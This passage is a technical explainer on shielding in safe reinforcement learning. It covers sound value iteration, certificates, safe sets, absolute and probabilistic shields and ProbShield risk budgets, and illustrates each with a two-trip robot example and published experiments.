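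A tight tolerance can still leave a much larger error. After n sweeps the value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), so the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the program runs for more than 6,000 sweeps and still stops almost 0.001 below the true risk. A short horizon also misses most of the long-run risk of 0.5, because the probability of a breach within 100 steps is only about 0.048.

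The error also affects realistic models. In the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, which used 80 problems, ordinary value iteration gave a relative error above one in a thousand on five problems in the model checker Storm and on seven in the tool mcsta. They also built a family of models on which other methods fail. In each model, two chains of n states start from the same point and lead to different ends. One action moves a step along the chain with probability ½ and otherwise returns to the start. Another jumps straight to one of the two ends, each with probability ½. The minimum probability of finishing at a given end is ⅓, but for n = 20 ordinary value iteration gives 0.247. Nine linear-programming solvers that use ordinary rounded arithmetic also failed once n passed some value between 18 and 34, and most reported about ½. Solving with exact fractions gave the right answer but took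 longer.

### Bounds from above

A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on risk, and ordinary value iteration supplies only lower ones, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall emphasise. Their remedy rests on a simple test. If a function β with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

B(β)(x) ≤ β(x) at every product state x,

so that the risk update raises it nowhere, then β(x) is at least V_min(x) everywhere. The reason is the order argument again. V₀ ≤ β, because β has to be 1 at violating states to pass the test. Hence V₁ = B(V₀) ≤ B(β) ≤ β, and so on for every Vₙ and for their limit.

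The earlier argument for memoryless policies also shows that a policy has a risk of at most β(x) from x if it takes, in each state, an action with the smallest average of β. So β gives a concrete policy that meets the bound, even if β is far from the true minimum.

In the two-trip world, β could be 0.05 in lab1 and corridor1, 0.03 in wash1, lab2 and corridor2, 0 in the two harmless final states and 1 at (office, *violated*). In corridor1 the update gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494, which is below 0.05, and the other states pass as well. The test never accepts an invalid bound, but it can reject a valid one. If β were 0.025 in lab2, the test would fail there because the update returns corridor2's value of 0.03, even though 0.025 is above the true risk of 0.02.

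Hamel-De le Court et al. call β an inductive ε-upper bound if it passes the test and is within ε of V_min. They name three methods as the fastest ways to compute such a bound, with none clearly faster than the others.

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1 (with the zero-risk states held at 0). The true value always lies between the two results, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. At the slow state, the first sweep gives 0.0005 and 0.9995, so the gap is 0.999 and the program continues. Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes 6,905 sweeps. Without the zero-risk search, the upper run would stay at 1 forever in the "wait" state.

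The method in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) also computes the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. In a model without choices, let b(x) be the probability of a breach from x within k steps, u(x) the probability of being undecided after k steps, and M the highest risk of any undecided state. At the state where the risk is M, M ≤ b + uM, and therefore M ≤ b/(1 − u). So over the undecided states, the largest value of b(x)/(1 − u(x)) is an upper bound on the risk and the smallest is a lower bound. At the slow state, b is 0.0005 and u is 0.999 after one step, so both bounds are already 0.5. In larger models the ratios differ between states, and the bounds converge gradually. With several actions, the method also has to ensure that its bounds hold whichever actions are best.

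Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration, raises the result slightly, and applies the test to the raised function. If the test fails, it iterates further and tries again. At the slow state, doubling the premature result gives a guess of 0.001. The update raises this to 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.001499, so the guess fails the test. Any guess of 0.5 or more passes.

Hartmanns and colleagues found optimistic value iteration a sensible default, but no method performed best on all their problems. In Storm, optimistic value iteration, sound value iteration and interval iteration gave no wrong results. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong results, sound value iteration 13 and interval iteration 12. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to faults in the code that merges end components.

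### Certificates

Faulty code or rounding can produce a wrong result even when the algorithm has been proved correct. Since the test for β takes one update per state, a separate and much simpler program can check the result. Chatterjee and colleagues use this to make model checkers produce certificates. For an upper bound on V_min, the certificate is β itself. A lower bound needs more than a function that the update never lowers, because such a function can still be too high. For example, the value 1 at the "wait" state passes that test. The certificate for a lower bound therefore also includes the distances from the zero-risk search, which prove that the risk is positive at every state where the bound is positive.

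Value iteration in ordinary computer arithmetic often produces certificates that narrowly fail the exact test because of rounding errors. Chatterjee and colleagues rounded every operation in the safe direction and replaced each new value with a weighted average of the old and new ones, so that the sequence keeps moving strictly towards the solution. With these changes, or with exact policy iteration, they certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Certified policy iteration typically took up to twice as long as the uncertified version, and certified interval iteration took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Computations usually timed out on models with more than ten million states.

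They also proved their checking program correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The program usually takes less than 30 seconds for models of up to about a million states. The proof does not cover the step that builds the model from its description, so the checker would not detect a mistake there, such as reading the first label twice.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares this approach with older certificates based on linear programming. The older certificates prove a bound only at the initial state, while β gives a bound at every state, as safe sets require. The paper modifies the older certificates to cover all states too. Designers can run most of these calculations with existing tools. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MDP in Python, compute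 its probabilities and extract the best policy. The same risk update also works with sets of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use a β that passes the test under the worst probabilities in these sets.

### Safe sets

A non-violating state can still be dangerous, as (office, *carrying*) shows. A safe set therefore collects the states whose risk lies below a chosen level ε, and Goodall and Belardinelli define four kinds on the product MDP:

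- S(π, ε), the states x with V_π(x) < ε;
- S(π, a, ε), the states x in which Q_π(x, a) < ε, where the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards;
- S\*(ε), the states x with V_min(x) < ε;
- S\*(a, ε), the states x in which Q_min(x, a) < ε.

The starred sets contain the corresponding sets of every policy, because no policy has a lower risk than the minimum. Each non-violating state in S\*(ε) has at least one action a for which it belongs to S\*(a, ε).

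The idea comes from control theory, where Abate, Prandini and colleagues defined such sets in 2008 for systems that mix discrete modes with continuous quantities, such as the on/off state of a heater and the temperature of the room. They computed the sets with the finite-horizon recursion. Goodall and Belardinelli apply the definitions to the product, so membership depends on the state of the rule as well as the state of the world.

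For the eight reachable pairs of the two-trip world, the table of risks gives the following sets.

| Level ε | States in S\*(ε) | Actions with Q_min below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | (wash1, *clean*), (lab2, *carrying*), (corridor2, *carrying*), (wash2, *clean*), (office, *clean*) | "long" in corridor2, and the only action in each of the other four states |
| 0.12 | these five, (lab1, *carrying*) and (corridor1, *carrying*) | every action in these seven states, including "short" in both corridors |

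At a threshold of 0.03, the initial state is outside the safe set, so no policy can keep the risk of the whole run below 0.03. At 0.12, both ways are allowed in both corridors, yet a robot that takes the short way twice has a risk of 0.19. Each short choice is allowed on its own only because Q_min is the risk when the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

The safe sets of a particular policy can be much smaller. If π always goes short, its risk is 0.19 in lab1 and corridor1 and 0.1 in wash1, lab2 and corridor2, so S(π, 0.03) contains only the two harmless final states. S(π, 0.12) leaves out corridor1, but the action "long" is safe there under the same policy and threshold, since going long once and short afterwards has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118. An action can thus be safe in a state outside the safe set, because the policy would have chosen a different action there.

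Because the inequality is strict, S\*(0) is empty, even though the risk in (wash2, *clean*) is zero, and S\*(0.02) excludes corridor2, whose risk is exactly 0.02. A designer who wants zero tolerance has to use ≤ instead.

In practice, a program compares ε with a computed risk, and an error in that number can put unsafe states in the safe set or leave safe ones out. If value iteration stops at 0.0005 in the slow state, the program includes that state at ε = 0.03, although half of all runs from there break the rule. Using an upper bound β prevents this error, but the program may still exclude states that belong in the set. At ε = 0.04, the rounded β above excludes corridor1, where β is 0.05 but the true risk is 0.0396.

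## Blocking actions one at a time

A shield uses the computed risks to block actions while the agent runs. The simplest shields judge each proposed action using only the current product state, without tracking the risks the agent has already taken. Some allow only actions that carry no risk, while others allow any action whose risk is not much larger than that of the safest one available.

### The world as an opponent

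If the agent must never break the rule, it matters only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the environment as an opponent in a safety game. The environment may pick any outcome that the model allows, and the agent wins if the play never reaches a violating state. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this worst-case approach. Designers may lack the data to estimate probabilities, and some applications cannot tolerate a single violation.

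The game needs much less than a full MDP. Its states combine the property automaton with an abstraction, a second automaton that accepts every sequence of actions and labels the world can produce. The abstraction may also accept sequences that never happen, and it can be finite even if the world has infinitely many states.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as their example. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. The agent's task is to save heating energy, which the abstraction does not model.

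On a product MDP, the graph search for states with zero minimum risk already solves this game, and the states it leaves form the winning region W. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible next states all lie in W, which are those with Q_min = 0. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the environment reveals a label before the agent chooses an action, so the search keeps a state if the agent has a suitable action for every label. Koenighofer and colleagues search in the opposite direction, growing the set of dangerous states from the violating ones, in time linear in the size of the game. Alechina and Logan point out in their lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, that the game can be very large because it contains the property automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

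The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the level to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time.

The robot with two trips to make gets no such shield, because its start lies outside the winning region. Suppose the designer adds an action "wait", which keeps the robot where it is, to both corridors. Every non-violating state the robot can reach then belongs to W, and the shield allows only waiting in the corridors. The robot stays in corridor1 for ever. It obeys the rule, which never requires it to wash, but it never reaches the second laboratory.

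### Why a check at each step protects the whole run

The winning region W is inductive, which means that every allowed action from a state in W leads to another state in W, whatever the environment does. A run that starts in W therefore never leaves it, and W contains no violating state. The shield needs no memory beyond the product state.

The argument depends on the limit being exactly zero. Q_min(x, a) is an average of V_min over the possible next states, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. With any higher limit, an action can be allowed even though one of its possible next states is violating. At a limit of 0.12, for example, the robot is allowed to go short in corridor2, where its next state is violating with probability 0.1.

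For the same reason, the absolute shield never alters a policy that already satisfies the rule with certainty. Such a policy has zero risk, so it takes only actions with Q_min = 0, and the shield allows all of these. Heck and colleagues therefore call the shield maximally permissive.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result for a designer who knows only the abstraction. For any action that the shield blocks, they construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and the run so far, and that gives every move the abstraction allows a positive probability. If the agent takes the blocked action in this MDP, a violation has a positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The designer cannot rule out that this MDP is the real world, so the shield has to block the action.

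Permissiveness is thus relative to the abstraction. If the actual inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 95 litres, but a shield built for inflows of up to 2 litres per second would still stop it.

The opposite error, an abstraction that excludes something the world can do, is more dangerous. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, so if the water level jumped by ten litres in a second, the shield would allow every action from then on. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". The argument for it is that the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the abstraction. If such an observation counted as a loss instead, the opponent could win any game by breaking the model.

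### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Heck and colleagues show how to convert each type into the other. A pre-shield made from a post-shield lists the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. In the other direction, the post-shield replaces any action that is not on the pre-shield's list, keeping only the safest actions and rescaling the agent's probabilities for them.

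The pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that accept such a list. The post-shield also works with a policy that can no longer learn, and the agent needs no information about the shield. To keep corrections close to the agent's preferences, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one outside the ranking only if no ranked action is safe.

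Suppose the robot chooses "short" and the shield makes it wait. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from this correction. It can record a punishment for "short", which teaches it to avoid the action without suffering the consequences, although the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. Or it can credit "short" with the reward it received for waiting. The learned policy may then rely on unsafe actions, which is harmless as long as the shield corrects them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that was executed.

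If the shield's corrections stay the same over time and the learner sees the shield's state, the shielded environment is itself an MDP. Any learning algorithm that converges on MDPs therefore still converges with the shield in place.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four small domains, which are now mainly of historical interest. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15×9 grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. In the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and was not punished for corrections found the best path.

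A simulated car controlled by a neural network learned to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing early without divers. The shield prevented every violation and left the learning curve unchanged. In the water tank task, the shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded one took much less time.

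The grid abstractions were exact, so these experiments show little about how well a shield works with a rough abstraction. Koenighofer and colleagues ran a harder test, with a delivery drone that had to avoid a second drone. They designed the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to collide. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but the shielded agent had no collisions at all and converged in a fraction of the time. These results are averages over five runs.

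### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, start from cases in which absolute safety is out of reach or leaves the agent too little room to explore. A fixed limit on the risk of each action is an obvious alternative, but in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. They therefore compare each action with the safest one in the same state. For a parameter δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows action a in state x exactly if

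δ · Q_min(x, a) ≤ V_min(x).

For δ > 0, this means the action's risk may be at most 1/δ times the lowest possible risk. A higher δ is stricter. With δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, with δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk, and with δ = 1 only the safest actions remain. The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on the increase in risk, but the formal definition uses this ratio.

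In corridor2, without the "wait" action, the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and "short" has a risk of 0.1. The shield allows "short" if δ is at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. In corridor1, where the agent still has a second trip to make, the same ratio is 0.0396/0.118, so the shield allows "short" up to δ ≈ 0.336.

The safest action always passes the test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action and the shield leaves V_min unchanged. A program can therefore compute the risks once, store them in a table and adjust δ while the agent runs. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes.

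Heck and colleagues replace Q_min(x, a) with its average under the agent's action probabilities, which extends the rule to agents that choose actions at random. At δ = 0.3, the shield then lets the robot go short in corridor2 with probability up to 0.58, but blocks it from always going short there.

If the safest action has zero risk, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, so any δ above 0 allows only actions without risk. When the robot can "wait" in the corridors, the relative shield is therefore as strict as the absolute one, and the robot again stands still, even at δ = 0.001.

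### Ten steps ahead in PAC-MAN

Jansen and colleagues compute the risks over a finite horizon, which was ten steps in their experiments. They do this because the probability of a violation over an infinite run is often 1, errors in a learned model accumulate with time, and fewer states matter over a short horizon. For example, if a robot has to keep fetching samples for ever, every action has a long-run risk of 1. A fixed limit below 1 would then block all actions, while the δ rule would block none, because δ · 1 ≤ 1.

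Their main test was PAC-MAN, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The researchers learned the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. They left the dots out of the safety model because dots affect the score but not the danger, which reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They used the model checker Storm to compute the risks piece by piece, on models of roughly a million states. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 points if a ghost caught it and 1 point at every step. The results cover 300 training games.

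| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Share of games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 584 s | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it had almost no effect on winning when there were three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. The simple learner also used only three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, so the unshielded scores are a weak baseline.

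In a second test, a fork-lift had to deliver packages in a warehouse with other vehicles. The shield was active only at the crossings closest to the exit. The share of successful episodes was 0.16 with no shielded crossings, 0.31 with two, 0.59 with four and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference. The paper reports scores and success rates, but does not compare the probability of a violation with any limit a designer might set. The group published the work in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*.

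### A fixed limit on each action

Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that use a fixed limit ε. An action is safe if, after it, some policy keeps the probability of a violation within h steps at or below ε. Apart from the horizon and the treatment of equality, these are the actions for which the current state belongs to S\*(a, ε). Unlike the δ rule, this rule can leave the agent with no allowed action. For example, at ε = 0.03 and with a long enough horizon, both ways out of corridor1 exceed the limit. The designer therefore has to provide a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action.

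They tested this rule with a delivery drone in a grid where wind pushed it off course with probability 0.05. The horizon was 20 steps and ε was 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training. The drones with ε = 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with ε = 0. These two drones flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone, whereas the drone with ε = 0 went all the way around. In this example, tolerating some risk improved learning, and the shield still ruled out the most dangerous routes.

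### Reweighting instead of blocking

Some shields make dangerous actions less likely without forbidding them. Yang and colleagues introduced one such method, the probabilistic logic shield, in 2023. As Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, describe it, a small logic program computes the probability P(safe | s, a) that action a is safe in state s. The program combines rules with uncertain facts, for example a neural network's estimate that there is a pedestrian in the next cell. The shield then multiplies the agent's probability for each action by this number and rescales:

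π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The formula is differentiable, so gradient-based learning can continue through the shield, and the method needs no model of how the world moves.

The correction can be mild. Suppose the robot picks "short" and "long" in corridor2 with probability ½ each, and "short" is safe with probability 0.9 and "long" with probability 0.98. The shield lowers the probability of picking "short" to 0.45/0.94 ≈ 0.479, which reduces the risk only from 0.06 to about 0.058. A robot that always picks "short" keeps doing so, because the rescaling cancels the reduction. The shield completely blocks only actions that are certain to be unsafe.

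The method usually checks only the next step, so it may let a car accelerate towards a green light even though the car could be unable to stop later. Ascari and colleagues therefore apply the same formula to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next crossing. They define an option's safety as the product of the safety probabilities at each step, averaged over the courses the option could take. A second learned function, the safety critic, estimates this average from observed transitions, so the method still needs no model.

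They tested it in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten training runs for each method. On one map, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step, so braking late often failed. There, the option shield led to 98% fewer violations than one-step reweighting when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic learned along with the agent. On a larger map, one-step reweighting led to few violations, but the agent learned to reach the goal only with the option shield. The rules in these tests were correct and the sensors were free of noise, so the results do not show how well the method works with the uncertain perception for which the logic shields were designed.

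### What a limit on each action allows over a whole run

The δ rule does not limit the risk of the run. In the two-trip world without waiting, the highest risk a robot can accumulate under the shield changes in jumps.

| δ | Where the shield allows "short" | Highest risk of a run |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 (for example 0.15) | on both trips | 0.19 |
| above 0.2, up to about 0.336 (for example 0.3) | on the first trip only | 0.118 |
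| above 0.336 | nowhere | 0.0396 |

A designer with a threshold of ν = 0.12 could pick δ = 0.3 from this table, but the choice does not carry over to another model, because the table gives the maximum risk of this shielded model for each δ. If the robot makes ten trips instead of two, δ = 0.3 allows "short" on every trip except the last, and the risk can reach 1 − 0.9⁹ × 0.98 ≈ 0.62. The shield is most lenient early in a long run, when the unavoidable risk of the later trips is already large and going short adds little in proportion.

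The horizon also affects which actions are blocked. If the program calculates risk over at most three steps from corridor1, it leaves out the second trip. The ratio is then 0.2 in both corridors, so δ = 0.3 blocks "short" in both, and the highest risk is 0.0396. The rule can also block actions whose risk is low. If the two ways had risks of 0.01 and 0.002, the ratio in corridor2 would still be 0.2, and δ = 0.3 would still block "short".

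Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the rule with high probability. Q_min is calculated on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action, and the shield makes this assumption again at every step. They consider a cautious alternative, which assumes the worst later choices and allows an action only if its risk then stays below a fixed limit. At a limit of 0.12, the robot would have to go long in corridor1 and could take any action in corridor2, with a risk of at most 0.118. At a limit of 0.1, the shield would block both ways out of corridor1, because even going long has a worst-case risk of 0.118. The robot would be stuck, although going long twice has a risk of only 0.0396. Jansen and colleagues mention both dangers, that a shield may be too restrictive and that it may leave a state with no allowed action.

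The fixed limit ε has the same weakness, which Koenighofer and colleagues knowingly accept. In their example, a run of four steps may have a violation probability of at most 0.1, and a certain risky action is acceptable only once. Their shield allows it at every step, because the safest behaviour afterwards would always meet the limit. They argue that a shield that allowed it only once would penalise the agent for risks it had already survived. A robot that reached the washroom by the short way is indeed no more likely to break the rule from there than one that took the long way.

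A threshold on the whole run, however, limits the risk measured from the start. At ν = 0.12, the robot may go short on either trip but not on both. In corridor2, the shield would have to block "short" for a robot that went short earlier and could allow it for one that went long, but both robots are in the same product state, (corridor2, *carrying*).

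## Limiting the risk of the whole run

To guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run, a shield has to account for the risk the agent has already taken. ProbShield, a method by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, adds this information to the state as a risk budget, a number that starts at the threshold ν and limits the risk the agent may still take. Two robots in the same product state can have different budgets, so the shield can allow one an action that it denies the other.

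### States and actions with a budget

An augmented state (s, q, y) consists of a product state x = (s, q) and a budget y between 0 and 1. In each augmented state the agent chooses two things:

- a probability d(a) for each action a;
- a budget v(x′) for every product state x′ that could come next.

The world then moves to one of these states x′, and the agent continues from there with the budget v(x′). The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions.

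1. The average of the next budgets is at most the current one: Σ d(a) · P⊗(x, a, x′) · v(x′) ≤ y, where the sum runs over all actions a and next states x′.
2. No budget is below the minimum risk: v(x′) ≥ V_min(x′) for every x′.

The second condition gives every violating state a budget of 1, so under the first condition each chance of an immediate violation uses up some of the agent's budget. The second condition also stops the agent from entering a state with a budget that no policy could keep to.

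The agent may divide the risk budget unevenly. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with probability ½ each. Room A offers a high-reward action with a risk of 0.2 and a harmless one, while room B offers only harmless actions. With a budget of 0.1, the agent can give both rooms 0.1, but then it may take the high-reward action only half the time it is in room A. It does better to give room A 0.2 and room B nothing. The average is still 0.1, and the agent can take the high-reward action whenever it reaches room A. By contrast, the guarantee of Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield relies on limits for the individual steps that add up to at most the threshold.

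At ν = 0 all the budgets have to be 0, and the method reduces to the absolute shield.

### The robot with a threshold of 0.12

In the two-trip world, the robot starts in (lab1, *carrying*) with a budget of 0.12 and takes it to corridor1 unchanged. There it chooses a way. If it goes short, the first condition reads

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 · v(wash1) ≤ 0.12,

so the budget in wash1 is at most 0.02/0.9 ≈ 0.0222. This is just above the minimum risk of 0.02, so the shield accepts the choice. If the robot goes long, the condition is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 · v(wash1) ≤ 0.12, and the budget in wash1 can be as high as 0.102.

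In corridor2, "short" has a risk of 0.1 and "long" has a risk of 0.02. A robot with a risk budget of 0.102 may take "short", but a robot with a budget of 0.0222 has to take "long" unless it chooses at random. If it takes "short" with probability z, it needs 0.1z + 0.02(1 − z) ≤ 0.0222, so z is at most about 0.028.

The shield therefore allows short then long and long then short, each with a risk of 0.118, but blocks choosing short both times. The relative shield at δ = 0.3 and the cautious rule with a limit of 0.12 each allow only one of the two mixed orders.

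As Koenighofer and colleagues object, the shield penalises the agent for risks it has survived, because the threshold also counts the runs that went wrong. Of 1,000 robots that take the short route on the first trip, about 100 break the rule immediately. The threshold allows 120 breaches in all, so the remaining 900 may cause only 20 more, a rate of 20/900, or about 0.0222.

The budget also replaces the count that the robot in the first building had to keep. A budget of 0.1 falls to 0.0526 after the robot's first walk to the washroom and to 0.0028 after the second. A third walk would need a budget of at least 0.05, so the shield now lets the robot head for the laboratory only with a small probability.

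### Why the total stays within the threshold

The proof that the shield limits the risk of the whole run uses induction on the number of steps. Let rₙ(x, y) be the highest probability of a breach within n steps from the augmented state (x, y), over all policies that meet the two conditions. The claim is that rₙ(x, y) ≤ y for every n.

For n = 0, the probability is 1 in a violating state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 everywhere else. Now assume the claim for n. A policy that chooses d and v in (x, y) reaches each x′ with the budget v(x′), so its probability of a breach within n + 1 steps is at most

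Σ d(a) · P⊗(x, a, x′) · rₙ(x′, v(x′)) ≤ Σ d(a) · P⊗(x, a, x′) · v(x′) ≤ y.

The first inequality holds by assumption and the second by the first condition. Since the bound holds for every n, it also holds for the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule. In the initial state y = ν, so the risk of the whole run is at most ν.

The agent also always has an allowed action. Its budget y is always at least V_min(x), because the designer has checked this at the start and the second condition ensures it afterwards. The agent can therefore take an action with the smallest Q_min and set the budget for each possible next state to that state's minimum risk. The average of these budgets is exactly V_min(x), which is at most y.

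The same argument works with an upper bound β in place of V_min if β passes the earlier test, B(β) ≤ β, and is at most ν in the initial state.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so the limit also holds for a half-trained agent. But the limit applies to each run separately, so an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes with ν = 0.05 may break the rule in about 50 of them.

### What the shield costs in reward

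Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall also prove that, with the exact minimum risk, the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best safe policy of the original model. The shielded agent can copy the actions of any policy π whose risk is at most ν, setting each next budget to the probability that π will break the rule after the run so far and the move to that state. These budgets meet the second condition because no policy has a lower risk than the minimum. They meet the first because π's current risk is the average of its risks one step later, and its risk at the start is at most ν. The agent therefore earns the same reward as π.

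The best policy under the shield can also be memoryless and deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same augmented choice at a given (s, q, y). That choice may still involve picking randomly between two actions.

When β is an upper bound on the minimum risk, the shield can be stricter than necessary. The rounded β from the two-trip world assigns 0.03 to wash1 instead of 0.02. Going short in corridor1 then needs a risk budget of at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127, so at ν = 0.12 the shield allows it only with probability up to 0.91. As β approaches the minimum risk, the best shielded reward approaches the optimum, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν (Slater's condition). Without this condition, ν could equal the minimum risk at the start, and any β even slightly too high there would leave the agent with no admissible budget.

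Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues later put a number on the loss. Their theorem concerns sets of possible probabilities, where the first condition has to hold in the worst case, and it includes known probabilities as a special case. Let e be the largest gap between β and the minimum risk, x₀ the initial product state, and

ε = e / (e + ν − β(x₀)).

If the total undiscounted reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε. For discounted reward it is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where Z is the largest absolute reward of a single step. With the rounded β, e is 0.0104 and ε is about 0.13, so the theorem only guarantees a loss below 0.26B. If β is accurate to 0.0001 everywhere, ε is about 0.0012. The bound gets worse as the threshold approaches the minimum risk, because the denominator of ε shrinks.

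When the shield uses a simplified safety model that omits details the agent can see, the theorem also requires that the history in the safety model determine the full history. For example, suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the robot earns a bonus for speed. It could go short twice on bonus days, with a risk of 0.19, and long twice on other days, with a risk of 0.0396. The overall risk would be 0.115, which is below 0.12. But a safety model without the bonus has only one state for the corridor, so the robot has the same budget there on both kinds of day, and the shield never lets it go short twice. The shield cannot relax this restriction because it has no information about how often bonus days occur.

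A shield that lets the agent match the reward of every safe policy may also still interfere with some of those policies. The agent has to supply the budgets along with its actions. In the two-room example, a shield given only the proposed actions could not determine whether the agent plans to use its budget in room A. Heck and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about shields for probabilistic safety.

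### Making the choice small enough to learn

Ordinary learning algorithms pick from a finite list of actions or output a fixed number of real values, but the augmented choice contains a probability distribution and a budget for each next state, which must together satisfy an inequality.

ProbShield first simplifies the choice of distribution. For fixed budgets, the first condition is a single linear inequality in the probabilities d(a), so the allowed distributions form a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. Each corner is either an action that the agent may take with certainty, or a mixture of one such action and one forbidden action that uses up the budget exactly. In corridor2 with a budget of 0.0222 and nothing reserved for wash2, the corners are "long" and the mixture that takes "short" with probability 0.028 and "long" otherwise. Every other allowed distribution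 is a weighted average of corners, so an agent that chooses among the corners at random can still produce any allowed distribution.

The number of corners varies from state to state, but a neural network needs a fixed-length list, so Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall have it pick an ordered pair of actions (i, j).

- If action i is allowed, the agent takes it.
- If only j is allowed, the agent takes the mixture of the two with as much of i as the budget permits.
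- If neither is allowed, the agent uses a weighted average of the corners.

With k actions, the list has k² entries, so it has 16 for a robot that moves in four directions and 400 for one with 20 actions. The budgets are still continuous in this version.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also propose that the agent choose budgets only from a set of corner points. Once the agent has fixed a mixture of at most two actions, the allowed budgets form a box cut by one inequality, and this region again has finitely many corners.

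This keeps the agent safe, but it can reduce reward. Suppose that both rooms in the earlier example offer the lucrative action with a risk of 0.2, and that the budget is 0.2. The best choice gives each room 0.2, so the agent can always take the lucrative action. The corners either give both rooms nothing or give one room 0.4 and the other nothing. An agent restricted to the corners earns half as much, even if it chooses among them at random.

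The number of corners is also a problem because it can grow exponentially with the number of next states. Their version allows separate budgets for each action in the mixture, which doubles the number of budgets.

Their program avoids the corners. It adds the same margin m to the minimum risk of every next state, capped at 1, and chooses the largest m that meets the first condition. Finding m requires sorting once and solving one linear equation. If even m = 0 fails that condition, the program replaces the agent's distribution with a known safe one. In corridor1 this rule gives wash1 the budget of 0.0222 calculated above. It also finds the best budgets when both rooms have high rewards, but when only room A does, it gives each room 0.1 and the agent misses half the reward.

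### Experiments

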